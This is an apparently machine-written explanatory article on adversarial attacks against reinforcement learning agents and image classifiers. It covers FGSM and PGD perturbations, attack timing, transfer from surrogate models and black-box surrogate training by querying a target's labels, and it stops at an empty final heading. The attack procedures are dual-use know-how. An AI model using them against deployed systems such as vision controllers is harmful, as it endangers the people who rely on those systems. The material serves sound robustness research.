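# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents and why hiding the gradient does not stop them

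## How an agent's observations can be turned against it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Many agents use a neural network to choose actions from their observations. These networks have a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers, which is that a well-chosen change to the input can completely change the output, even if the change is too small for a person to notice. An adversarial attack on an agent makes such changes to its observations while it is acting. Huang, Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this on Atari video games in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), where agents that played well on clean images scored much lower on slightly altered ones.

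The simplest of these attacks need the gradient of the agent's network, which gives the direction in which to change each input. One possible defence is therefore to hide the gradient from the attacker.

### The loop and the network inside it

The Atari agents that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues built in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) are a convenient example of how reinforcement learning works. At each time step the agent receives an image of the screen and picks one of the legal game actions. The emulator, a program that imitates the game console, updates its internal state and the score, then returns the next image along with a reward equal to the change in score. This repeats until the game ends. One such run is an episode, and the total reward an agent collects in it is the return, the usual measure of how much an attack hurts. (During training, algorithms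 usually count later rewards for somewhat less than earlier ones.)

The agent sees only the image, not the emulator's internal state, and an attacker can exploit the difference between the two. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), by Schott, Delas and colleagues, describes attacks of this kind as altering only the observation. The attacker intercepts the observation, adds a perturbation and passes the result to the agent, while the environment continues from its true state. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) gives the example of a robot arm whose camera image an attacker has doctored. The object on the table has not moved, so the attack causes harm only through the agent's own action. The damage can build up, because a bad action leads to a new state in which the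 agent must act again.

A policy is the function that maps an agent's observation to an action. It may output a single action or a probability for each possible action, and in all the cases here it is a neural network. For Atari, Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84×84 pixels. They stacked the last four frames because a single frame does not determine the situation in the game, so the network takes 84×84×4 = 28,224 numbers as input. These pass through two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, and then a layer of 256 units. The network has one output per action, and the games had between 4 and 18 actions.

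### Three ways to train the policy

DQN (deep Q-network), the algorithm from that 2013 work, estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Training nudges each estimate towards the reward just received plus the best Q-value available at the next step, using past experiences drawn at random from a memory. Once trained, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the same observation always produces the same action.

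TRPO, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, learns action probabilities directly. The algorithm runs whole episodes, estimates how much better each action turned out than the policy's average from that state, and makes the better actions more likely. Large updates can ruin a working policy, so TRPO limits how much the new probabilities can differ from the old ones, as measured by their average KL divergence.

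A3C also learns action probabilities. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) trained two outputs together: an actor that gives the probabilities and a critic that estimates the return expected from the current state. An action that does better than the critic's estimate becomes more likely. Many copies of the agent play at once, each in its own copy of the game, and all update one shared set of weights. Because the copies have varied experiences, A3C doesn't need DQN's memory of old ones.

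### The input gradient and FGSM

The input gradient is a list of numbers, one for each input value, showing how a model's output or loss changes when that value changes slightly. The loss measures how far the output is from a desired one. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker instead uses the input gradient to adjust the input and raise the loss, without changing the weights. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

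What is the best use of such a list? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear function, where the answer is exact. Let the output be a weighted sum of the inputs, g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let the attacker add an amount ηᵢ to each input, never more than ε in either direction. The output then changes by w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. No term in this sum affects any other, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time: add ε where the weight is positive, subtract ε where it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and no permitted change could contribute more. The best perturbation is therefore

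η = ε · sign(w)

and it raises the output by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and n the number of inputs.

Near a given input x, the loss J of a nonlinear neural network is approximately linear, J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇ₓJ. The input gradient ∇ₓJ takes the place of w, so the same argument gives η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). Adding this η to the input is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in one step.

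Tiny changes to an Atari agent's input can be enough to change its action because their effects add up over 28,224 input values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of ε = 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. Yet changing every input by that amount can shift the output of a linear function whose weights all have magnitude 0.01 by 0.001 × 0.01 × 28,224, or about 0.28. If that output were one action's lead over its nearest rival, and the lead were 0.2, a decrease of 0.28 would make the agent switch actions.

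Suppose instead that each input goes up or down by 0.001 at random. Most of the contributions cancel, so the shift has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.001 × 0.01 × √28,224, or about 0.0017. The attacker's perturbation changes each pixel by the same amount but produces a shift 168 times as large as this standard deviation. The effect of chosen changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical effect of random changes grows only with its square root, so the gap widens as the number of inputs increases. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave little protection against chosen changes. A classifier of handwritten digits trained on images with random noise of size ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise.

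*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this linear picture on piecewise-linear networks and found that an image and its FGSM version generally lie on different linear pieces, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This undermines the claim that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. It matters much less for the use of FGSM, which requires only that the signs of the gradient remain a decent guide over a distance of ε, and the error rates above suggest that they often do.

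Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many small steps of this kind. It recomputes the gradient at each step and moves any input that has gone beyond ε back to the limit. Schott and colleagues estimate that PGD needs tens to hundreds of passes through the network, compared with one for FGSM, but it usually finds stronger perturbations.

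Both methods need to know the right action for each frame, but nobody has labelled it. Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained policy is usually right and treated its preferred action as the correct answer, so raising the loss makes that action less likely. DQN adds another difficulty because it picks the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to the image almost never alters which value is highest, so the gradient of the agent's choice is zero nearly everywhere. To compute the attack, they converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which is a smooth function, while the agent itself went on picking the highest value. They could do this because they had the whole network and could take the gradient from just before the step where it vanished.

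FGSM also tries only to change the agent's current action, while the attacker wants to reduce the agent's total reward, and some changes of action don't reduce it. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) identify this as the main weakness of gradient attacks on agents, because the attacks treat each time step separately and ignore future reward.

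### Knowing the network and altering its input

Researchers usually classify attackers by their knowledge of the target. A white-box attacker has the target's architecture and weights, and a black-box attacker does not. The term "black-box" covers very different situations, and a defender who hides the weights may still leave a good deal of other information exposed.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it |
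|---|---|
| The architecture and weights | Compute the input gradient exactly and run FGSM or PGD |
| The output scores for inputs of the attacker's choosing | Estimate the gradient from how the scores move, or fit a model to them |
| Only the chosen action, for inputs of the attacker's choosing | Search by trial and error, or fit a model to the actions |
| The training environment, such as the game or simulator | Train another agent on the same task |
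| Recordings of play | Fit a model that imitates the recorded behaviour |

Attackers often have several kinds of knowledge or access at once. Huang and colleagues considered two black-box attackers, both of whom had the training environment. One also knew the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, and lacked only the random starting weights. The other did not know the algorithm or its settings. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) separates attackers who obtain a score for every class from those who obtain only the final decision. It also notes that a model behind a web interface typically charges for each query, which gives attackers a reason to limit their queries.

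An attacker may not even need to query the target by submitting inputs and observing its responses. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and an environment that matched the task. The attacker made no queries while preparing the attack and searching for perturbations.

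Knowing how an agent works is separate from being able to change what it observes, though discussions of these attacks tend to conflate the two. If a company publishes the weights of a driving policy, anyone who downloads them can work out a damaging perturbation for any camera frame, but can't use it until they find a way to alter the car's camera feed or the road surface. Conversely, someone who controls the connection between camera and controller can rewrite every pixel without knowing what network receives the images. He and colleagues list the attacker's knowledge and capabilities separately in their threat model, the statement of what an attack assumes. Their black-box attacker knows nothing of the target's internals but can still perturb its observations.

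The same holds for Fan and colleagues. Their black-box attacker lacks the weights, the gradient and any answers to test inputs, but still has a great deal of power, because it reads each observation as it arrives and can change every number in it, within ε, before the controller acts. The size of ε also affects where the attacker can intervene. A change of 0.001 per pixel, as in the worked example, is too small for an 8-bit image to hold, so the attacker has to alter the numbers after the software has converted the image and before the network receives them. Paint on a road cannot produce such a small change and would need a larger, cruder one.

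Hiding the gradient only deprives an attacker of knowledge about the network; it doesn't prevent them from altering the agent's observations. Securing the camera feed is meant to prevent that tampering, and if it works, the attacker's knowledge of the network hardly matters.

### Borrowing a gradient from another model

An attacker without the target's gradient can train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, and use its gradient to make adversarial inputs. These inputs can also fool the target because the weak points of different networks overlap. Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial input made for one model to fool another, often one with a different architecture. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) attributes much of the interest in transfer to its use in black-box attacks.

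Attacks made for one model often work on another, but not always. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found that two models trained for the same task share a significant fraction of the directions in which changing an input causes an error. The models' decision boundaries, where one answer changes to another, also lie close together. The researchers also constructed cases where attacks do not transfer, which they took as a hint that a model might be defended against transferred attacks even if it remains vulnerable to direct ones.

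Agents gave a further reason for doubt, because they gather their own training data by playing, whereas two image classifiers can learn from the same fixed set of pictures. What an agent encounters depends on how it already plays. Huang and colleagues noted that two agents trained on the same game might therefore end up quite different inside, perhaps different enough that an attack developed using only one would fail against the other.

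Withholding the gradient makes some sense as a defence, because FGSM and PGD cannot run on the target without it, and an attacker who perturbs a high-dimensional input at random makes almost no progress. Gradient masking refers to defences that make a model's input gradient absent or useless to an attacker but do not correct the inputs the model gets wrong. Whether this stops an attack depends on whether the attacker can find a good enough direction for the perturbation some other way, and on how much effort that takes.

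## Atari agents trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C

Huang and colleagues attacked trained agents. They compared DQN, TRPO and A3C to see whether any of them produced agents that were harder to mislead. They also compared an attacker who has the agent's own network with one who must compute gradients on a different agent's network.

### Twelve combinations of game and algorithm

The four games were Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Pong is a simple form of table tennis in which the agent moves a paddle up and down and scores between −21 and 21 per game. The other three are shooting games. The researchers trained agents on each game with DQN, TRPO and A3C. All twelve combinations used the same small network, taken from the 2013 DQN work, so differences between the algorithms can't come from the architecture.

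For each combination of game and training algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that reached at least 80% of the best score over the last ten training iterations. In some cases, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one policy qualified. This selection is appropriate because attacking an agent makes sense only if it plays well. Each reported score is the average return over ten episodes.

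Training one policy with TRPO or A3C took 200 million steps, or one and a half to two days on a rented cloud machine. Training one with DQN took two days. An attacker who doesn't have the target's network needs about as much time, because they have to train their own agent.

### Three limits on the perturbation

The original FGSM changes every input value by the same small amount. Huang and colleagues added two versions that can concentrate the change in fewer places. Each uses a different norm, a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers. In the table, d is the number of input values (28,224 here) and g is the input gradient of the loss.

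| Norm | What the attacker must keep within the limit | Limit | Best perturbation for a linear loss | Limit at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any one value | ε | ε · sign(g) | 0.001 |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | ε√d | ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂ | 0.168 |
| ℓ1 | The sum of the sizes of all changes | εd | Push the values with the largest gradients as far as they will go, until the budget runs out | 28.2 |

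Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so an ℓ1 budget of 28.2 is enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white.

The researchers chose these limits so that a perturbation of exactly ε in every value just meets all three, but they are not equally strict. Any perturbation that satisfies the ℓ∞ limit also satisfies the ℓ2 limit, and any that satisfies the ℓ2 limit also satisfies the ℓ1 limit, so the ℓ1 attacker has the most freedom. By the linear approximation, the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by roughly εd times the average size of the gradient's entries. The ℓ2 attack replaces that average with the root mean square, which is never smaller. The ℓ1 attack would replace it with the size of the largest entry if the attacker could put the whole perturbation into one pixel. But a pixel can't go beyond black or white, so the attacker also has to change the pixels with the next-largest entries.

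### Large losses from changes too small to see

Attacks that used the agent's own gradient worked on all four games and against all three algorithms. In many cases, an ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the average return by half or more. As in the earlier example, this is a change of about a quarter of one grey level, so saving the frame as an 8-bit image would round it away.

At a given ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage, as expected from its looser constraint. It makes large changes to a few pixels, so rounding the pixel values would not remove them, although a person might notice them. In one frame of Pong, the best ℓ1 perturbation against a DQN agent drew a fake ball below the real one. The agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

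Agents trained with DQN were more susceptible than the others, especially to ℓ∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared FGSM with random noise on an A3C agent playing Pong and found that FGSM succeeded at far lower levels. Kos and Song put its advantage at an order of magnitude or more. For the random noise, they added to each pixel a random amount between zero and a fixed maximum. A maximum of 0.02 or less made little difference to the agent's play, while 0.05 or more made it much worse. The agent's input was one frame of 42×42 pixels, or 1,764 numbers. By the linear argument, the advantage of a chosen perturbation over a random one grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it should be about four times as large for the agents of Huang and colleagues, which had sixteen times as many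 inputs.

Kos and Song also mapped the action their agent preferred as they moved a single frame along the FGSM direction and along a random direction perpendicular to it. The map was a patchwork in which small movements could change the action. Some of these changes are harmless, because Pong's six actions include duplicates and amount to only three moves: up, down and stay. The patchwork remained after they merged the duplicates.

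### Attacking a policy whose gradient is zero

DQN's vulnerability is surprising at first, because it is the only one of the three algorithms whose policy has no usable gradient. Huang and colleagues replaced the maximum with a softmax, which provides a usable gradient, as a small example shows.

Suppose that the agent has two actions, up with Q₁ = 1.0 and down with Q₂ = 0.8. It goes up. Now brighten one pixel slightly, so that the values become 0.9999 and 0.8001. The agent still goes up, and a loss that depends only on the chosen action doesn't change at all. The softmax turns the original values into probabilities:

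p₁ = e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.8) = 2.718 / 4.944 ≈ 0.55

and p₂ ≈ 0.45. These do move when the Q-values move. The loss is the negative logarithm of the preferred action's probability, J = −log p₁ = −Q₁ + log(e^Q₁ + e^Q₂). Its gradient with respect to the image x is

∇ₓJ = −∇ₓQ₁ + p₁∇ₓQ₁ + p₂∇ₓQ₂ = p₂(∇ₓQ₂ − ∇ₓQ₁) ≈ 0.45(∇ₓQ₂ − ∇ₓQ₁).

The bracket is the difference between the gradients of the two Q-values, and it gives the direction that raises the Q-value of "down" relative to that of "up". FGSM keeps only the signs, so the factor of 0.45 drops out and the perturbation is ε · sign(∇ₓQ₂ − ∇ₓQ₁). If the entries of that difference have an average absolute value of 0.01, a perturbation with ε = 0.001 raises "down" relative to "up" by about 0.28. "Up" led by only 0.2, so "down" now has the higher Q-value, and the agent goes down because it still picks the action with the highest Q-value.

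The size of the factor hardly matters either. With Q-values of 100 and 80 it would be about two billionths, but the gradient's signs would stay the same unless the computer rounded the result to zero. With more than two actions, the gradient is a sum of such differences, one for each alternative action, weighted by that action's probability, so the softmax also affects the gradient's direction.

Picking the highest-valued action removes the gradient, but this step has no learned weights, so an attacker with access to the network can leave it out without losing anything the agent has learned. An attacker who saw only the chosen actions could not do this and would need a substitute, such as a surrogate model trained on those actions. The missing gradient did not stop white-box attacks, and the agents without one were the easiest to attack.

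Huang and colleagues did not establish why DQN did worst. One possible reason is that a DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. If a perturbation changes which action that is, the agent takes the wrong action every time it sees that frame, but an agent that draws its action from probabilities will sometimes still take the right one. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) points to the training loss. It ran the same 100-step PGD attack on a DQN agent and an image classifier, each time towards a randomly chosen wrong output, and found the agent much more vulnerable to small perturbations. A classifier is trained to score the right label well above the others, whereas DQN is trained only to estimate Q-values accurately, and the accurate values of two actions can be close together.

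### Perturbations made on another agent

Huang and colleagues tested what an attacker can do without access to the target's network by computing perturbations on one agent and feeding them to another. Both agents had learned the same game, using the same algorithm in the first test and different algorithms in the second. The researchers tried every pairing of the policies they had kept. Neither attack required querying the target.

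Attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the target agent. Perturbations computed from the target's own gradient lowered scores the most, followed by those computed from another agent trained with the same algorithm. Perturbations from an agent trained with a different algorithm had the smallest effect, but they still lowered scores significantly on most games, particularly at larger values of ε. An attacker without the target's gradient could therefore partly compensate by using a larger, more visible perturbation.

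The ℓ1 attack was an exception because, for most combinations of game and algorithm, it worked nearly as well using the gradient of an agent trained with a different algorithm as it did using the target's own. The fake ball in Pong suggests a reason, although the researchers did not test it. Any agent that has learned Pong must respond to a ball, so a convincing fake should mislead all of them. An ℓ∞ perturbation depends much more on the weights of the network used to compute it.

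In these results, lacking the gradient added only about two days of computing and made the attack somewhat less effective. But the attacker had two advantages that a real one might lack. The surrogate learned in exactly the same game as the target, and all the agents had the same architecture, so even the attacker who supposedly knew nothing about the target's algorithm was using a network built like the target's.

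In their 2026 experiments, He and colleagues removed the second advantage. Their DQN, A3C and TRPO agents used the same network as Huang and colleagues' agents, but the surrogates had different architectures and were trained with other algorithms. The table gives average returns under FGSM.

| Game | Target agent | No attack | FGSM with the target's gradient | FGSM with a surrogate's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
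| Pong | DQN | 19.83 | −20.31 | 18.38 |
| Pong | A3C | 21.00 | −20.35 | 20.25 |
| Pong | TRPO | 20.64 | −20.48 | 19.88 |
| Breakout | DQN | 356 | 34 | 118 |
| Breakout | A3C | 385 | 35 | 120 |
| Breakout | TRPO | 416 | 35 | 128 |
| Chopper Command | DQN | 3,556 | 401 | 2,015 |
| Chopper Command | A3C | 3,864 | 468 | 2,212 |
| Chopper Command | TRPO | 3,615 | 470 | 2,189 |

The transferred attack still removed about two thirds of the score on Breakout and about 40% on Chopper Command. On Pong it lowered the A3C agent's score by less than one point on average, although the same method, using the agent's own gradient, made it lose nearly every point. The Pong surrogate was trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, so training the surrogate with a similar algorithm evidently does not guarantee that the attack transfers.

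Hiding the gradient does not protect a Pong agent, because an attacker can find effective perturbations without seeing inside it. In addition to simpler attacks, He and colleagues tested their own, the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer. They trained it on 40,000 recorded episodes in which simpler attacks had perturbed the surrogates, so that it learned which sequences of perturbations harmed an agent most. It lowered the DQN agent's Pong score to −18.34 without using that agent's gradient. FGSM had failed on the same agent because its one-step perturbations did not carry over from the surrogate.

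### Choosing when to attack

Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame, which is wasteful because many wrong actions barely reduce an agent's return. In the two-action example, going down instead of up would lower the expected return by 0.2 if the Q-values were accurate and the agent played well afterwards. In Pong, the direction of the paddle matters a great deal just before the ball arrives but hardly at all while the ball is far away.

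Kos and Song found that adding an FGSM perturbation only to every tenth frame had little effect on their A3C agent. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between worked as well as computing one for each frame. This reuse cuts gradient computations by nine tenths and means that a perturbation can remain effective on frames other than the one it was computed from.

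Their third method used A3C's critic, the part of the network that estimates future return. The attacker perturbed a frame only when the critic's estimate for the original frame exceeded 1.4, which tends to happen when the agent is about to score. This rule led to about 120 perturbations per episode, compared with about 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, and it did far more damage. (The size of these perturbations is uncertain: the text of the paper gives ε = 0.001, and the labels on its graphs give 0.005.)

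Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, stated the timing problem formally. In an episode of L steps, the attacker decides at each step whether to attack, so there are 2^L possible schedules. The best one brings the return as low as possible without exceeding a fixed number of attacks. Finding it is impractical, because every action changes the observations that follow, so the researchers used a rule of thumb. For each observation s they computed

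c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, and the maximum and minimum run over all actions. They attacked only when c(s) reached a threshold. A large value means that the agent strongly prefers one action to another, which in a well-trained agent is a sign that the choice matters.

DQN does not output action probabilities, so Lin and colleagues applied a softmax to its Q-values, as Huang and colleagues had done. If two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.8, their probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45, and c is 0.10. If the attacker's threshold were 0.5, they would not attack that frame. If the values differed by 3, c would be about 0.91 and they would attack. This calculation uses only the agent's outputs, so someone who could read its action probabilities could time an attack without a gradient, though they would still need a way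 to make the perturbation.

Lin and colleagues made the perturbation with a method by Carlini and Wagner instead of FGSM. The method searches step by step for a small change that produces a chosen wrong output, in this case the action the agent ranked lowest. FGSM only pushes the agent away from the action it ranks highest. They stopped the search once the largest change to any pixel was below 0.007, which is just under two grey levels. Across five games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command), attacking about 25% of the time steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them.

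The same researchers also tried to steer an agent into a situation the attacker chose, which they called the enchanting attack. They trained a model to predict future video frames from a sequence of actions, then used it to search for a sequence that would lead to the target situation. They perturbed the observation so that the agent took the first action in the plan, then planned again from the resulting state. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on three of the five games. It did worse on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

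Later results make selective timing look somewhat less efficient. When He and colleagues gave the attacker the target's gradient, attacking every frame usually did more harm than the selective methods of Kos and Song and of Lin and colleagues. On Chopper Command, attacking every frame reduced the DQN agent's score from 3,556 to 401, while Kos and Song's method reduced it to 770 and Lin and colleagues' method to 1,181. He and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the critical frames. Selective timing is still useful to an attacker who wants to avoid detection, since it leaves most frames untouched.

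### Whether DQN is really the weakest

The evidence for the ranking of the algorithms is thin. Huang and colleagues tested one to three policies for each combination of game and algorithm and ran ten episodes for each result. Their networks had two convolutional layers, and much larger networks may behave differently.

Huang and colleagues also relied on one-step attacks because they take little computation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, a paper from later in 2017, found attacks that did more harm than theirs to a DQN variant. On mountain car, where the agent observes only two numbers, even an attack that picked among sampled perturbations did better than FGSM. Random search has a good chance of working with so few inputs. A weak attack can also distort a comparison between algorithms. If FGSM does less damage to an A3C agent, the agent may be more robust,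 or its gradient may predict the effect of a perturbation of size ε less accurately. Researchers now tend to test agents with several attacks. For example, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) tested its DQN agents on Atari with both the attack of Huang and colleagues and a ten-step PGD attack.

Later work partly supports the ranking. Lin and colleagues found DQN more vulnerable than A3C on most of their games, but not on Pong, one of the three games where Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially weak. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) reports that ordinary DQN agents on Atari failed badly under PGD at ε = 1/255, a single grey level, while ordinary A3C agents did about as well as some DQN agents trained to resist perturbation. The paper offers two explanations. The first is that the A3C network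 had max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small region and so absorb some small changes. The second is that A3C's more random training may have accustomed the agent to occasional wrong actions. The second explanation might also apply to the results of Huang and colleagues, but the first cannot, because their agents all had the same architecture.

*RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019) used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and counted the perturbations it needed to reduce each agent's return by about 490 points. The attacker needed an average of 6.95 perturbations against DQN, 7.72 against PPO (a successor to TRPO) and 8.71 against A2C. This order agrees with that of Huang and colleagues, but the differences are small.

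*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) compared pretrained A2C and PPO agents on Atari under constant FGSM attack. PPO scored higher than A2C on every game without an attack, but A2C tended to withstand the attack better. This is evidence against Lin and colleagues' suggestion that stronger agents may be more robust, which they based on A3C generally playing Atari games better than DQN.

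Two benchmarks from 2026 do little to settle the matter. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes 17 methods for training robust agents, but the standard algorithms in its online experiments were PPO, TRPO and SAC, not DQN or A3C. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) did include DQN, along with PPO and SAC, and used SAC, an actor-critic algorithm, for continuous controls such as engine thrust. Its agents received 8 numbers as input when landing a spacecraft and 25 when driving on a motorway, instead of images.

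Mohan and colleagues averaged each agent's return over a range of ε and divided it by its return without an attack, so 1.0 means no loss. On the landing task, DQN scored 0.793 under FGSM and SAC scored 0.967. Under ten-step PGD, DQN did better, scoring 0.848 to SAC's 0.590. These scores are not fully comparable, because SAC's perturbations were limited in ℓ2 norm and DQN's in ℓ∞ norm. PPO had barely learned the landing task, so its results there are weak evidence about robustness. On the motorway task, none of the attacks had much effect on any undefended agent. Which algorithm looks weakest evidently depends on the task and the attack.

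The closest recent repeat is by He and colleagues, who used the same three algorithms, the same network and six games that included the original four. Under white-box FGSM, DQN kept the smallest share of its score on Seaquest (0.7%, against 2.3% for A3C and 4.2% for TRPO) and on Chopper Command (11%, against 12% and 13%). On Breakout it kept slightly more than the others, and on Pong all three lost almost every point. The attack may have been too strong to reveal a difference between the algorithms. He and colleagues allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.5. If they used the same brightness scale as Huang and colleagues, that is about nine times the ℓ2 limit at ε = 0.001, where many of the 2017 agents had already lost half their score.

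## A classifier that returned only labels

An attacker who has a DQN agent's whole network can get around the missing gradient by skipping the last step, but an attacker who sees only the chosen actions cannot. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) uses a thought experiment to explain why hiding the gradient from the second attacker is still a weak defence.

Most image classifiers can output either a probability for every class, such as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat, or only the most likely class, "airplane". An attacker can use the gradient of the probabilities to find which changes to the image make "cat" more likely. But when the classifier outputs only a label, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it was for DQN's choice of action.

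Switching modes doesn't correct any of the classifier's mistakes, though. It still labels as a cat every altered airplane that it labeled as a cat in the first mode. The attacker has lost a convenient way to find such images, but images found another way will fool the classifier just as well.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for defences of this kind in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* (2016). One of their examples is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no useful gradient because it gives each input the label of the most similar training example. To test whether an attacker can find the errors without the model's gradient, they attacked commercial services using only the labels those services returned.

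### The right direction from the wrong boundary

A one-dimensional example shows the idea behind their attack. Suppose a target takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns "up" below 0.6 and "down" from 0.6 on. Its slope is zero everywhere except at 0.6, where the output jumps. The attacker has an input of 0.55, wants the output "down", may change the input by at most 0.1, and doesn't know where the jump is.

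The attacker submits 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The target answers "up" to the first three and "down" to the last three. The attacker then fits a smooth curve for the probability of "down". The six points are symmetrical about 0.5, so a natural choice is

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))),

where the steepness of 10 is arbitrary. At 0.55 this curve has a value of 0.62 and a slope of 10 × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 2.4. The slope is positive, so a larger input makes "down" more likely. FGSM uses only the sign and moves the input from 0.55 to 0.65, and the target answers "down".

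The surrogate's boundary is at 0.5, while the target's is at 0.6, so the surrogate already classifies the starting point of 0.55 as "down". The attack still works because the attacker needs the surrogate only to find which direction to move the input. The error does make the surrogate a poor guide to how far to move it. With a limit of 0.04, the input would have reached only 0.59, where the surrogate gives "down" a probability of 71% but the target still returns "up". An attacker with a rough surrogate is therefore better off using a larger perturbation than the surrogate indicates.

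Finding the right direction is harder for an image than in one dimension, where there are only two directions and a coin toss picks the right one half the time. A 28×28 image has 784 pixels, and FGSM needs a sign for each, but the surrogate doesn't have to get them all right. In a linear function whose weights all have the same magnitude, a surrogate that gets a fraction p of the signs right achieves 2p − 1 times the greatest possible change in the output. If it is right about 60% of the pixels, it achieves about 20% of the maximum. Random signs typically achieve 1/√784, or about 3.6%.

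Papernot and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement between their surrogates and a digit classifier they had trained themselves. They compared the signs of the two input gradients over 10,000 images, and a statistical test showed that the signs were not independent. The signs matched most often at pixels in the centre of the image, where the digits are, and they matched more often as the surrogate's training progressed.

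### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

The attacker knows what kind of input the target accepts and which labels it can return, but not its architecture, weights or training data. The attacker cannot query every possible input, because 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each allow 256^784 different images. It therefore has to choose queries that reveal as much as possible.

1. Collect a small set of plausible inputs, S₀.
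2. Choose an architecture for the surrogate, such as a convolutional network if the inputs are images.
3. Submit every new input to the target and record the label it returns.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled inputs.
5. Make one new input from each existing one, add the new inputs to the set, and go back to step 3.

The fifth step is Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. If F is the surrogate, Õ(x) the label the target gave to x, and S_ρ the set after ρ rounds, the next set is

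S_ρ₊₁ = {x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ} ∪ S_ρ.

J_F(x) is the Jacobian matrix, a table of derivatives with one row for each class and one column for each pixel. The square brackets pick out the row for the target's label, and sgn keeps only the signs. If the target labels an image a 7, that row shows how the surrogate's score for "7" responds to each pixel. To make the new image, the attacker brightens each pixel with a positive derivative by λ and darkens each pixel with a negative derivative by λ. Papernot and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

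The step resembles FGSM but goes the other way, raising the score of the current label. The attacker is still training the surrogate and isn't yet trying to fool a model. The surrogate is sensitive to changes in this direction, so the target's label for the new input is a good check on what the surrogate has learned. Papernot and colleagues later found that reversing the sign of λ every few rounds gave a better copy. After nine rounds, a neural network surrogate trained this way matched a neural network target on 89.28% of test images, compared with 78.01% when every step had the same sign. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels beyond black or white, so they have to be clipped.

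Every round doubles the number of inputs, so ρ rounds starting from n inputs take n · 2^ρ queries. Ten rounds starting from 100 images would take 102,400. To reduce this, the attacker can let the set double for the first σ rounds and then create new inputs from only κ randomly chosen ones per round, which takes n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With σ = 3 and κ = 400, the same ten rounds take 3,600.

Once the surrogate is ready, the attacker runs FGSM on it and sends the resulting images to the target.

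### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

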